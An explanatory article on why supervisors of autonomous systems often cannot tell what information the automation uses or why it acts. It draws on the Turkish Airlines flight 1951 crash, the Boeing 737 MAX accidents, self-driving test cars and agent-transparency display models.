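# Lack of transparency in autonomous systems: why operators cannot tell what information a system uses or why it acts or does not act

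## What an operator of an autonomous system may fail to understand

An autonomous system lacks transparency when the person in charge of it does not know what information it is using and cannot understand why it acts or fails to act. Both problems arose when a test car belonging to Motional, a robotaxi developer, kept stopping near a traffic cone. The safety driver assumed that the cone was the problem, but the car stopped again after researchers removed the cone. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), an account by one of the company's engineers, explains that the planning software was reacting to a stopped vehicle that did not exist.

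An autonomous system here is any machine or program that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without step-by-step human commands. The operator is the person who supervises it while it works and can intervene. The safety driver was an operator, unlike the engineers who later studied the car's data. The distinction matters because an engineer can spend a week on a question that the driver has to settle in a second or two. Transparency is the degree to which the operator can understand what the system is doing, why, what information it is using, and what it will do next.

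### Reasons and information

Operators often know neither what information a system uses nor why it acts, but they can also know one without the other. Airline pilots, for example, know that the autopilot uses altitude, speed, heading and the route they entered. They may still be unable to say why it has begun to descend, because it responds differently to the same inputs in different modes. A mode is a set of rules that the autopilot follows until a pilot or the software switches it to another. *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), a report from the U.S. Air Force's chief scientist on how airmen and autonomous systems should work together, cites research in which even highly trained pilots did not fully understand all the modes of their navigation and guidance systems.

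An operator may know the rule an autonomous system follows but not the information it is applying the rule to. The ground-collision system on F-16 fighters, for example, monitors for an impending impact, projects escape paths, takes control at the last possible instant and returns the aircraft to the pilot with its wings level. A pilot can know this rule without knowing which height and terrain figures the computer has at a given moment, and knowing the rule is not much help if those figures are wrong.

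An operator can also easily confuse the information a system receives with the information it uses. In another Motional test, the car detected a cyclist and stopped, so the safety driver had good reason to think the planning software was taking the cyclist into account. According to Tomov, it was not, and a backup safety system was braking the car. The U.S. Air Force report explains that autonomous systems in general have their own sensors and input sources, which may differ from what the operator sees, and their own computer models for interpreting them. The operator and the system can therefore act on very different pictures of the same scene, and neither has access to the other's.

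The definition includes the words "or fails to act" to cover omissions, in which the system does not act although the operator expected or needed it to. An omission raises the same two questions as an action, but nothing happens to draw attention to it. When a car does not slow for a pedestrian, the driver has to notice that it is not slowing, and then cannot tell from the driver's seat whether the software missed the pedestrian or detected the pedestrian but gave that too little weight.

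### Situation awareness and mental models

These gaps do most harm under supervisory control, where the system takes in information, decides and acts by itself while a human sets the goals and steps in when necessary. A supervisor depends far more on what the system shows than someone steering by hand does, because the person steering learns from every movement of the wheel.

To step in at the right moment, the supervisor needs situation awareness. Mica Endsley, the Air Force's chief scientist when the 2015 report came out, divides it into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and projecting what comes next. The driver beside the cone perceived that the car had stopped but misunderstood why. This mistake also leads to a wrong projection, because a person who blames the cone will expect the car to drive on once the cone is gone.

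Situation awareness concerns the present moment, while a mental model is the operator's longer-lasting working belief about how the system behaves and what it responds to. "It stops for cones" is a small mental model, and it would have shaped what the driver looked for on the next run. According to the U.S. Air Force report, even human teammates who sit in the same place and read the same displays can interpret them differently, because they have different goals and mental models. A person and a machine have less in common than two people do, so they may be more likely to interpret the same information differently.

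Training is the traditional way to give operators a correct mental model of a system. In the conference talk *Explainable and Transparent AI*, Endsley (2019) explained why training is no longer enough for systems that learn. Their behaviour may change with daily, weekly or monthly updates, so an organisation cannot train its operators only once. An operator trained on an earlier version may competently apply a belief that is no longer true.

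### Display transparency and explanation

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by a US expert committee, describes two remedies, display transparency and explanation. Display transparency is real-time information about the system's state, reasons and plans, and it directly supports situation awareness. An explanation describes the factors that led to an action or omission, usually after the fact. It mainly corrects the operator's mental model, so it may not help until the next occasion. In the committee's opinion, operators in fast military work will have to base their decisions mostly on the display, because nobody under heavy workload can absorb a long explanation. It thought both could influence the decision when operators have time to review a recommendation before acting on it. The committee asked for research on which information to provide before, during or after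 an operation.

The line between the two is not sharp. CW-Net, the software module that Motional's researchers added to their planner, shows the driver phrases such as "Approaching Stopped Vehicle" while the car is moving, in effect giving a reason in real time. The division is still useful to a designer because a driver with two seconds to brake cannot read the history of a decision, and an investigator learns little from a warning light that went out an hour ago.

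An explanation can also be easy to follow but false. "The car stops because of the cone" was plausible, since the cone was in plain view each time and cars should avoid cones. A faithful explanation must meet a stricter standard than plausibility by identifying the factors that produced the behaviour. Removing the cone was a crude but sound test of faithfulness, because if the cone had been the cause, removing it should have changed what the car did.

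Software, like people, can give explanations that are plausible but false. Tomov contrasts CW-Net with methods that describe a car's decisions in natural language, whose output may be understandable without being accurate. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, CW-Net avoids this by requiring the final part of the planner to use the same concepts that appear in the explanation when it decides what the car does next. Both descriptions come from institutions that helped build the method, so they are best read as statements of what the design is meant to guarantee.

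An unfaithful explanation misleads the operator about one event, and it may also lead to over-reliance, which means accepting a system's action or advice when it is wrong. The National Academies committee cites studies in which explanations increased people's trust even when they contained no meaningful new information. An operator who gets no explanation at least knows that information is missing.

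### Other meanings of transparency

Public debate about AI also uses the word "transparency" for several other things, and a system can have all of them while its operator still does not understand what it is doing. One is disclosure by companies. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, a philosophical paper, lists two sources of opacity among others: institutions fail to communicate that they rely on AI or how their systems work, and people entitled to an explanation lack expertise. Disclosure matters to customers, regulators and anyone affected by an algorithm's decisions, but it does not help a safety driver understand why the car has just braked.

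Publishing source code does not help the driver either. Drivers cannot read code while driving, and in a learned system the code mostly specifies how to multiply and add numbers, while the behaviour depends on the values those numbers took during training. Opacity here has a narrower meaning than in the philosophical paper. It means that people cannot follow a system's internal computation, even with full access to it.

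Engineers also use "transparency" in a sense close to the opposite of the operator's. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a review of experiments, distinguishes "seeing-through" from "seeing-into" transparency. A seeing-through design makes the machine unnoticeable. For example, someone who controls a distant robot with fast, responsive equipment can handle objects as though no automation stood in between. A seeing-into design shows users what the machine is doing, why, and what it will do next.

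A specification that asks only for "transparent automation" could therefore produce either automation that operators can see into or automation that they see through, as if it were not there. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020), a report for the nuclear power industry, considers this ambiguity serious enough to recommend a separate word, "apparency", for the seeing-into sense. The report does not reject seeing-through design, since fail-safe automation that runs invisibly in the background can free operators for other work. But that argument depends mostly on the automation being fail-safe, and the report treats MCAS, the automatic flight-control function implicated in the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, as a deliberate case of seeing-through design. Only seeing-into design counts as transparent for a person who may have to correct the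 machine.

### From cockpits to learned systems

Decades before self-driving cars used machine learning, people were already complaining that supervisors could not follow what automation was doing. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the central argument in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983. She wrote that designers automate a task because they regard people as unreliable, then leave people to do whatever the designers could not automate, including monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails. She added that if a computer makes the decisions because it can weigh more factors than a person can, or weigh them faster, then no person can properly check those decisions as they happen.

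Later in the same decade Earl Wiener, a human-factors researcher at the University of Miami, observed airline crews as computerised cockpits came into service. He reported that pilots kept asking what the automation was doing, why it was doing that, and what it would do next. In *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, Wiener described the equipment as highly reliable, but the crews' work had changed. It now took less physical effort and much more planning, choosing between alternatives and monitoring. He also warned of new and more serious forms of human error.

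Wiener's three questions roughly parallel the three levels of situation awareness, and van de Merwe and colleagues still describe seeing-into transparency in almost the same words. None of Wiener's questions is about what information the automation has. The 2015 U.S. Air Force report covered this, saying that airmen should be able to judge whether an autonomous system was working properly, whether it was getting good data, whether it was within the range of situations its programmers had provided for, whether its actions would meet the operational goals, and how much confidence to place in it. Four years later, Endsley's first question was what the system knows and does not know about the situation.

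The 2015 report recommended that designers show a system's goals, assumptions and intended actions clearly, and warned that learning techniques would make systems harder to understand in new ways. Early AI programs could produce a record of their reasoning. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, applied explicit rules and could list the ones that had led to a conclusion. The National Academies committee found that such lists improved users' trust and insight, although they could give more detail than users wanted or rest on models of reasoning that users did not understand. This method does not carry over to a neural network trained on driving data, which has no explicit rules to list. Endsley noted that researchers can extract rules from learning algorithms, but doing so is itself research, and the next update may make the results obsolete.

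### Unshown information and unreadable information

An operator may thus lack information for either of two reasons, which call for different remedies. The first is that the designers have not displayed information that exists in readable form inside the system, such as the autopilot's current mode, the sensor on which the computer is relying, or the fact that a backup brake has come on. A programmer could find these values in the software. Designers must still decide which to show the operator, where and when, which can be hard but does not require a scientific discovery.

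Some of the information an operator lacks is not stored anywhere in the system in a form that a display could show. A trained network that stops a car contains no entry labelled "reason for stopping", only a very large set of numbers that together make the car stop. No display can show a reason that nobody has managed to extract from those numbers, and a more polished screen may make matters worse if its designers substitute a guess. Someone assessing a product can often find out whether the information is available by asking the developer what triggered a particular past action. If the developer can answer straight from a log, the operator could have had the answer too, but if answering would take a research project, a new interface will not provide it.

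Both problems occurred in a single stop during Motional's cyclist test. The backup braking was a definite event that ordinary software can record and display. The planner's disregard of the cyclist was harder to see, and CW-Net revealed it. This kind of research makes unreadable information readable. CW-Net linked the planner's decisions to named concepts, so a screen could show a value for "approaching stopped vehicle". However, the planner was experimental and had known gaps, and CW-Net covered only concepts that people had labelled in advance. If the car had been reacting to something else, the driver would have had no name for it.

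## Finding the point at which the operator loses track

An operator's confusion usually shows at the end of a chain of events, when a car stops or an engine stays at idle. It may have begun several steps earlier, in a part of the machine that has no display at all. To find the place, an investigator can take one decision and follow it through the system, asking at each step what happened:

1. Sensor: what did the instrument measure, and was the reading right?
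2. Choice of source: if several instruments measure the same thing, which one did the software use?
3. Estimate of the situation: what did the software compute from the readings, for example that an aircraft is about to touch down?
4. Decision: which rule or mode did that estimate trigger?
5. Override: did another component block the decision or work against it, as the backup brake did in Motional's cyclist test? A missing component matters too. In the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, the developers had disabled the factory-fitted emergency brake.
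6. Action: what did the machine physically do?
7. Display: what did the screens, lights and sounds show the operator, and when?

Three further questions apply at every step. Could the operator have seen what was happening? Had anyone taught the operator that the system worked this way? If not, could the operator have inferred it, in the time available, from other things in view? If any answer is "yes", the operator had a way of knowing what the system was doing, though perhaps a slow one. The operator loses track at the first step where all three answers are "no". The investigator should still continue to the end of the chain, because a wrong belief formed early can make correct information look normal later, and there may be a second gap.

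The answers have to rest on what the operator had available at the time. In *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, a study for the Dutch inquiry into the crash described next, Dekker (2009) points out that investigators had ample time and outside experts to reconsider choices the pilots made in minutes. He adds that records of what people did never fully explain why they did it.

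### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

On 25 February 2009 a Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul crashed in a field about 1.5 kilometres short of the runway at Amsterdam. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. The first officer, who was new to the aircraft type, was flying under the captain's instruction, and a third pilot was observing them as a safety pilot. The fullest account is the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), which draws on both flight recorders.

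The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height by timing a radio signal reflected from the ground. The right altimeter supplied height readings to the right autopilot, which was steering. The autothrottle, the computer that moves the thrust levers, used the left altimeter and would switch to the right one only if the left marked its reading as unusable. The left altimeter gave a height of -8 feet and marked it as valid because -8 was within the range it could report.

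Just before a normal touchdown, the autothrottle reduces the engines to idle in a mode called "retard flare". The software enters this mode when the height is below 27 feet, the flaps are out by more than 12.5 degrees, the autothrottle is controlling speed, and the aircraft is neither holding a selected altitude nor moving to one. The false reading met the height condition, and the crew met the others during a normal approach by extending the flaps and setting the autopilot to descend at a selected rate.

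| Local time | Height and airspeed | What happened | What the cockpit showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:24:14 | 2,000 feet, 168 knots | The crew began the descent; the autothrottle entered retard flare and pulled the levers to idle | "RETARD" on both pilots' displays |
| 10:24:46 | 1,300 feet, 169 knots | The aircraft met the glide path, the ideal line of descent to the runway | "RETARD", unchanged |
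| 10:25:10 | 900 feet, 158 knots | The crew selected landing flaps, then a speed of 144 knots | Thrust levers still at idle |
| 10:25:23 | 750 feet, 144 knots | The speed fell below the selected value while the autopilot raised the nose | Airspeed below the selected speed |
| 10:25:38 | 126 knots | The crew was completing the landing checklist | An amber, flashing box around the airspeed |
| 10:25:47 | 460 feet, 107 knots | A pilot pushed the levers forward and the autothrottle pulled them back | Shaking control columns, the warning of an approaching stall |
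| 10:25:56 | About 350 feet | The crew applied full thrust, but the wings had already lost their lift | Further warnings, including "sink rate" |

The pilots knew something about the sensor fault, even though no flag marked the reading as bad. At times the captain's display showed -8 feet while the first officer's showed the true height, and false landing-gear warnings sounded during the descent. The operations manual did not list a faulty altimeter as a possible cause of these warnings, but the captain said "radio altimeter" after one of them. The safety pilot later announced a radio altimeter failure, 71 seconds before the stall warning.

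The pilots did not know which altimeter the autothrottle was using. No display showed it, and Boeing's manuals and training material for pilots omitted that it was normally the left one. The pilots could not have inferred this either, because the documentation suggested that the right-hand computer and altimeter governed the approach when the right autopilot was engaged. A fault on the left would therefore have appeared harmless. The Dutch Safety Board traced the arrangement to the original 737, whose designers gave priority to the captain's side of the cockpit.

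Dekker suggests the crew may have set up the cockpit to protect the automation from the bad altimeter. This is hard to establish because the right autopilot had been on since Turkey, as was usual when the first officer was flying. Whatever the pilots intended, anyone reasoning from the manuals would have reached the same wrong conclusion about the autothrottle.

No display showed the estimate that the aircraft was about to land, but the screens did show the resulting decision. The word "RETARD" replaced "MCP SPD", the label for holding the speed the pilots have set. But the 737 also uses "RETARD" for another mode, retard descent, which idles the engines during an ordinary descent and normally gives way to a mode that protects against low speed and lets the pilots move the levers. A pilot who remembered that this kind of descent should go with "MCP SPD" could have caught the discrepancy. Dekker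 thought this unlikely of a first officer on his 17th flight in a 737. Inexperience is a weaker excuse for the captain, who had almost 11,000 hours on the type.

At the override step, the autopilot and autothrottle were working against each other. The autopilot had the correct height and raised the nose to keep the aircraft on the glide path as the speed fell, while the autothrottle held the engines at idle for a landing. The design did not prevent the two modes from running together.

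For about 70 seconds, idle thrust looked right. Air traffic control had turned the aircraft towards the runway at a distance of 5.5 nautical miles, which left it about 170 feet above the glide path. It had to descend and slow down at the same time, so the crew wanted idle thrust. Idle thrust became wrong only because it went on too long. To detect this, the pilots had to notice that the aircraft had not stopped slowing and the mode label had not changed. Dekker cites research showing that people are poor at noticing when something fails to happen, particularly when the machine has so far behaved as they expected.

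The problem was different in the last 24 seconds before the stall warning, when the displays showed everything the crew needed. Nobody had to understand the altimeter wiring to see that the airspeed was 126 knots instead of the selected 144. But both pilots were busy with the checklist, and the captain had sent the safety pilot to warn the cabin crew about the landing. Using the procedure on this flight therefore reveals two gaps. No crew could have closed the first with the information Boeing supplied, and the second was that three qualified pilots did not take in the information in front of them.

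The first gap also did harm after the stall warning. The first officer probably pushed the levers forward within a second, as his training required, but the captain took control at the same moment and the autothrottle pulled the levers back to idle. In the autothrottle's usual mode for that phase of flight, the levers would have stayed where he put them. Nine seconds passed between the warning and full thrust. According to the Dutch Safety Board, simulator tests showed that immediate full thrust would have saved the flight. Once the aircraft had stalled, recovery would have taken 500 to 800 feet of altitude, more than it had left.

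### The Boeing 737 MAX

The choice of source was also a weak point in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, which together killed 346 people. MCAS moved the tailplane to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight, and on both fatal flights that sensor's reading was far too high. Boeing had intended an alert to appear when the two sensors' readings differed, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft whose owners had bought an optional display.

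Before the first crash, Boeing's pilot manuals did not explain MCAS. The company assumed that a crew would recognise the unwanted tailplane movement as a known type of failure and cut power to the tailplane motor. On the evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew did this in the same aircraft and landed safely, with an extra pilot in the cockpit. Pilots could therefore stop the movement without knowing its cause, though the next day's crew did not stop it.

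By the time of the second crash, Boeing and the US regulator had told airlines about MCAS. The Ethiopian crew cut power to the tailplane motor but could not move the tailplane back by hand, and after power returned, MCAS pushed the nose down again. Pilots now knew more about MCAS, but it still depended on a single sensor.

### Mode confusion and automation surprise

Researchers had described these problems long before either type of accident. Mode confusion means the operator believes the automation is in one mode when it is in another. An automation surprise occurs when the automation does something the operator did not expect and cannot readily explain. Mode confusion often leads to an automation surprise, but a crew may be wrong about the mode for some time without being surprised, as the pilots of flight 1951 were.

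In Wiener's three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines, about 55 per cent of the pilots agreed in a questionnaire that the automation still did things that surprised them. The pilots were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft, so a dislike of computers does not seem to explain their answers.

Nadine Sarter and David Woods, then at Ohio State University, studied the question with pilots of a different aircraft, the Boeing 737-300. They first collected accounts of surprising behaviour by the automation from 135 airline pilots and watched others in training. In a second study, published in 1994, 20 experienced pilots flew a simulated trip with events that tested their understanding of the flight management system, the computer that follows the programmed route. The pilots handled routine tasks well, but they sometimes lost track of the active mode or didn't fully understand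 how the modes worked together. These two problems caused most of their difficulties and appeared mainly in unusual situations with little time, such as an abandoned take-off.

Surveys count only the surprises that pilots noticed, so they miss cases in which the automation did something unexpected and corrected itself before anyone noticed. A simulator can reveal these cases, but 20 pilots are too few to show how often they happen on ordinary flights. Together, the studies suggest that mode confusion is not just a failing of a few weak pilots, and that a smooth routine flight is poor evidence that the crew understands the system.

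### Weighing the rival diagnoses

People who agree on the facts of flight 1951 still disagree about what went wrong. The Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the Dutch findings emphasised the crew's failure to follow standard procedures. James Albright, a pilot who writes about accidents, objects that the investigators blamed Boeing's design and treated the crew as bystanders. In *Case Study Turkish Airlines 1951*, he replies that they were bystanders. Dekker blames the design and what Boeing left out of its manuals. The official report does little to settle the matter because it never summarises how much each of its many factors contributed, according to a critical editor's note in SKYbrary's *B738, vicinity Amsterdam Netherlands, 2009*.

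The manuals are the easiest evidence to check. Training is at fault if the operator never learned a fact that is in the manual, but instructors have nothing to teach from if the manual omits it. Turkish Airlines' training on the 737 at least matched the industry standard, and no airline had the missing fact about the altimeter. Poor training therefore does not explain why the crew misunderstood the autothrottle, but it does help explain the slow recovery. The captain had last practised recovering from an approaching stall about thirteen years earlier, because European rules did not require pilots to repeat the exercise.

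Other crews' experience of the same fault is some of the best evidence for blaming the pilots. The same aircraft's autothrottle had entered retard flare too early on two flights in the days before the crash, and those crews landed safely. In 2004 Boeing reviewed two similar incidents, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. After statistical analysis and simulator tests, it concluded there was no safety problem, partly because pilots had enough warnings to intervene in time. The Dutch Safety Board disagreed and thought Boeing should have warned pilots then.

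These cases show that the hidden fault did not make a crash inevitable, but not that the other pilots understood it. The two earlier crews did not record the problem in the aircraft's technical log because it had not recurred on the return flight or could not be reproduced on the ground. The aircraft's data recorder had stored 148 false heights over 1,143 flights, and pilots reported only a few of them. Crews can recover without understanding a fault, by noticing that something is wrong and taking manual control, and the manufacturer may then assume that they understood it. A fair comparison would also need an approach on which idle thrust looked normal for more than a minute.

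It is harder to tell a bad display from an inattentive crew, because in both cases the record shows pilots who did not react. Eye-tracking in a simulator can help by showing whether pilots look at a label. Those who look and misread it need a clearer label, while those who never look need a cue that draws their attention. The Dutch Safety Board cites research from the 1990s which found that pilots do not actively look at the mode labels, and further work suggesting that the panels are poorly suited to monitoring. The Board also says that pilots could recognise a wrong airspeed from the needle's position on an old round dial, but have to read the moving tape on a modern screen. If most competent pilots miss a cue, carelessness is a poor explanation for why one crew missed it.

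Nobody can know whether the pilots of flight 1951 looked at "RETARD". The airline's manual required pilots to call out mode changes, but the voice recording contains no such call. Interviews showed that some of the airline's pilots made these calls while others only checked the display silently. If someone had said the word aloud, the crew might have asked why it was there, or they might equally have taken it for the harmless descent mode.

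The crew's failure to go around counts more heavily against them. Turkish Airlines required its pilots to abandon an approach in such weather if the aircraft was not stable at 1,000 feet. At that height the landing flaps were not out, the engines were at idle, the checklist was unfinished and the speed was slightly too high. A pilot can apply this rule without knowing anything about the autothrottle, which makes it useful when the cause of a problem is hidden. Dekker sees the decision to continue as an example of a common pattern, in which crews keep judging from moment to moment that an approach will work out. The research behind that view makes the decision understandable, but airlines adopted the rule because crews are prone to such judgments.

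We can also distinguish the diagnoses by asking what would have prevented the accident for an average crew on a busy day. In 2006 Boeing began delivering new 737s with software that compared the two altimeters and blocked retard flare when they differed by more than 20 feet. About 1,200 older aircraft, including this one, could not use it. Such a check would probably have kept the engines under normal control, although tests after the crash showed that the new software did not stop every false activation. After the accident Boeing advised crews to monitor their instruments carefully. Dekker objected that Boeing was telling pilots to watch the machine more closely when a single failure could still have the same effect.

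On this evidence, the crew lost track of the autothrottle because of its design and the incomplete manuals, and this led to a crash because they also did not watch the airspeed and missed the go-around. Boeing's position in 2004 depended on pilots catching the problem every time, which the studies of mode confusion had already given reasons to doubt.

The table applies the same reasoning to autonomous systems in general. Several causes can be present in one event, each at a different step.

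| Cause of the gap | Sign by which it shows itself | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty sensor passes its reading off as valid | Two instruments disagree and no fault message appears | Compare the instruments automatically and alert the operator when they differ |
| The choice of source is hidden | Operators name the wrong sensor when asked what the system is using | Show the source in use, and stop one bad source from controlling the action |
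| One label covers several modes | Operators look at the label and name the wrong mode | Give each mode its own label |
| The label or warning is easy to miss | Eye-tracking shows that operators rarely look at it | Add a sound or another cue that draws attention |
| The manual leaves out how the system works | Experienced instructors give the same wrong answer as trainees | Correct the manual and notify current operators |
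| Training is inadequate | The manual is correct, but operators cannot apply it in a simulated failure | Practise the failure without announcing it beforehand, and repeat the exercise |
| Operators are overloaded or inattentive | They catch a clear, familiar cue when they have little else to do, and miss it when busy | Move other tasks away from critical moments and assign one person to monitor |
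| Components work against each other | Logs show two components following incompatible goals at once | Block incompatible modes and tell the operator when one component overrides another |
| The system holds no readable reason for its decision, as in many neural networks | The developer cannot explain a past action from the logs | Find a way to extract the reason before designing a display for it |

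## Deciding what to show the operator, and when

A ship's computer holds thousands of values that designers could put on a screen, but an operator can read only a few of them in a minute. In choosing which to show, it helps to start from the decisions the operator must make, because much of the data has no bearing on those decisions.

### Starting from the operator's decisions

Goal-directed task analysis, a method Endsley developed, uses interviews to identify what operators need to know. Analysts ask experienced operators what they are trying to achieve, without reference to any existing screen, and divide each goal into smaller ones until they reach the decisions involved. For each decision, they ask what the operator would ideally know at all three levels of situation awareness. Other operators check the resulting list, and designers then compare it with the display to find what is missing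 and what could be removed because it serves no decision.

*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) distinguishes remote control, in which someone ashore steers an uncrewed ship in real time, from remote supervision, in which that person monitors the ship and intervenes only when necessary. In a fictional example of remote supervision, an uncrewed cargo ship is heading due north at 12 knots in fog. A ferry just over 4 nautical miles away, ahead and to the right, is heading west at 12 knots. If neither vessel changes course, they will pass about 0.2 miles apart in 15 minutes. The cargo ship's collision-avoidance system proposes to turn 30 degrees to the right and pass behind the ferry, and it will start the turn in 60 seconds unless the operator stops it.

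The operator's goal is to reach port without a collision, and the operator must decide whether to allow the turn, change it or stop it. Like an officer on the bridge of an ordinary ship, the operator needs to know where the other vessels are, which of them must give way and how far apart they will pass. Because a machine proposed the turn, the operator also has to judge whether the machine was following current instructions and using good data. Ship's officers may not mention this in interviews, since few have supervised such software, so analysts should also ask its developers how it can go wrong.

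### The three levels of SAT

The situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model describes what to show the operator about the machine itself, where an "agent" is an autonomous robot or program. Chen, Procci and colleagues proposed it for the U.S. Army in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). Its three levels correspond to Endsley's perception, understanding and projection. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed action. Level 2 covers its reasons, including limits such as fuel or terrain. Level 3 covers what it predicts will happen, how likely success is and how uncertain the prediction is.

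On the fictional ship, each level would let the operator catch a different mistake:

| SAT level | What the screen shows | Error the operator could catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1: what the system is doing | Avoiding ferry. Turning right from 000° to 030° in 60 seconds at 12 knots, then returning to route 3. | The operator switched the ship to route 4 an hour ago, but the system is still following the old route. |
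| 2: why | Ferry crossing from the right, so this ship must give way. Slowing to 6 knots would miss the 14:30 berth booking. | The port has moved the booking to 16:00, so the ship could slow down instead of turning. |
| 3: what will happen next | Closest approach to ferry 0.8 miles, in 12 minutes (0.6 to 1.0 if its course varies by 5 degrees). Assumes that the ferry does not turn. | The ferry always turns south for its harbour two miles further on, which would bring the vessels within 0.1 miles of each other. |

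The operator can notice the wrong route at level 1 without knowing collision rules. The level 2 error resembles a case in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a later account of the model. In that case, an agent plans around three constraints. The operator knows that one of them is unimportant and tells the agent to plan again without it. If the screen had shown only the finished plan, the operator might never have realised that a better one existed.

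At level 3, the stated assumption is more useful to the operator than the distance. The figure of 0.8 miles is calculated correctly, and the operator can see a problem with it only by knowing that it is based on the assumption that the ferry will keep going straight.

Endsley's levels build on one another, since people cannot understand something they have not perceived. Chen and colleagues did not intend the SAT levels to work that way, so a designer can leave one out. The researchers suggest that an operator under time pressure may need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome. If the ship's operator had ten seconds, a screen with levels 1 and 3 would be a reasonable choice. The operator would not notice the outdated berth booking, but that error alone would cause only a detour.

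A chart can show much of this without words. In FLEX-IT, a prototype for controlling uncrewed vehicles, a dashed line marks a proposed route and becomes solid once the operator confirms it. Chen and colleagues also describe a design in which the largest icons mark the vehicles that can arrive soonest, and an icon's opacity shows how well the vehicle suits the task. This lets the operator see at a glance why the software did not choose the nearest vehicle.

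### Different uses of the same levels

Specifying "SAT level 3" does not settle exactly what a display should show. The original report lists an agent's history of past performance under both level 2 and level 3. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017) compared the displays in five experiments, three of which used SAT. In one of the three, the step after the agent's reasons added uncertainties, such as the unknown effect of fog on a vehicle's speed. The other two added predicted outcomes at that step and uncertainty at a fourth step.

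*Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (Li, Chiossi and colleagues, 2025) moves the boundaries between levels again. It also takes three levels from Endsley, but puts goals at level 2 and planned actions at level 3, whereas SAT has both at level 1. Two experiments that report on "level 3" may therefore have tested quite different screens. A buyer or regulator would do better to list the items the screen must contain, as in the table for the ship, and use the level numbers as headings.

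### Purpose, teamwork and control

SAT focuses on one plan at a time, but an operator also needs to know about the system that produced it. In a 2004 review of research on trust in automation, John Lee and Katrina See divided this knowledge into purpose, process and performance. As Bhaskara summarises them, purpose concerns what the designers built the automation to do, process concerns whether its algorithms suit the situation, and performance concerns how it has behaved in the past and is behaving now.

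On the fictional ship, the operator might know that the software was designed for open water, that it predicts other vessels' movements by extending their present course, and that operators have overruled 9 of its last 200 proposals in fog. The operator can use this information to decide how carefully to check the present turn, and to see that the software is likely to handle coastal ferries poorly, but not to tell whether the turn is safe. The aim is for operators to trust the system as much as it deserves. Chen and colleagues say they do not expect transparency to raise trust, since an operator who learns that a system is unreliable should trust it less.

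Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, drew up a broader list for people who work with robots. Four of his categories concern the robot:

- Intention: why the robot exists and how it generally behaves, including when it may override a person.
- Task: what it is trying to do now, how far it has got and what it can do under these conditions.
- Analysis: how it turns data into decisions.
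- Environment: what it has detected about terrain, weather, threats and time limits.

Lyons illustrates the task category with a search-and-rescue robot hovering over one spot. Hovering looks normal to an operator who knows that the robot is checking a victim for signs of life, but it suggests a fault to one who believes that the robot is flying back to base. A label showing the current stage of the mission is enough for the operator to tell normal hovering from a fault.

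Lyons also included the division of labour between person and robot, which the original version of SAT left out and the 2018 version added. On the ship, the operator might assume that the software has radioed the ferry about the turn, when the developers left radio calls to the operator. The ferry's captain would then not know about the turn, even if the reasons for it and its predicted outcome were right. Lyons's last category is the robot's awareness of the person's condition, such as fatigue. A control centre could use this information to pass work to a colleague, but it does not help the tired operator to understand the ship.

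Coactive design, a method from robotics for planning how people and machines will depend on each other, has three requirements. Observability means each partner can see the relevant parts of the other's state and knowledge. Predictability means each can anticipate the other's actions well enough to rely on them. Directability means each can influence what the other does. *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy*, a review of work on people and robots, describes observability and predictability together as one of the most common ways to understand transparency. Coactive design adds directability, which matters because an operator who has found an error needs a way to correct it.

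Chen and colleagues describe directability as letting operators change the assumptions behind a plan and guide the problem-solving. The ship's operator could enter the new berth time and receive a new plan that slows the ship. If the only controls were "accept" and "take over", the operator would have to steer by hand because of one outdated booking, and might accept a poor plan to avoid that. Designers can test each item on a screen by asking what operators could do if they found it was wrong.

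### Showing which data the system used

None of the screens described so far would reveal the most dangerous error on this ship, which is that the software discarded a faint radar echo from a small fishing boat as a reflection from waves. The boat has no transponder and is lying still 2.2 miles away, ahead and to the right. On its present course the ship would pass a mile from the boat. The proposed turn would take the ship straight to it in 11 minutes, even though the level 3 display correctly predicted a safe distance from the ferry.

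Designers can easily leave this information out while following the SAT model of transparency, because the definitions of its levels do not mention which data an agent used. Chen and colleagues come close to including it in their plans for a robot that accompanies soldiers. Before crossing open ground, the robot needs information about where it could find cover, and it should notify the operator if it lacks that information. But software can report only the gaps it can detect. The ship's software detects no gap, because it received the echo and classified it.

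Lyons describes a case in which the operator needs to know where a robot's information comes from. The robot locates emergencies by combining satellite images with readings from ground sensors, and the operator learns that someone has compromised the ground sensors. The operator can take more manual control, but only if they know that the robot relies on those sensors. The crew of flight 1951 lacked this kind of information about the altimeter. According to the National Academies committee, Endsley and the psychologist Christopher Wickens have both stressed the value of showing which raw data a system includes in its assessment. Yet none of the five experimental displays, as Bhaskara describes them, listed the data that the software had left out.

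For the ship, three lines would do:

- Using: radar, chart, ferry's transponder signal (4 seconds old).
- Not using: camera, because of fog.
- Discarded: one radar echo, bearing 027°, 2.2 miles, classified as waves. It lies on the new course.

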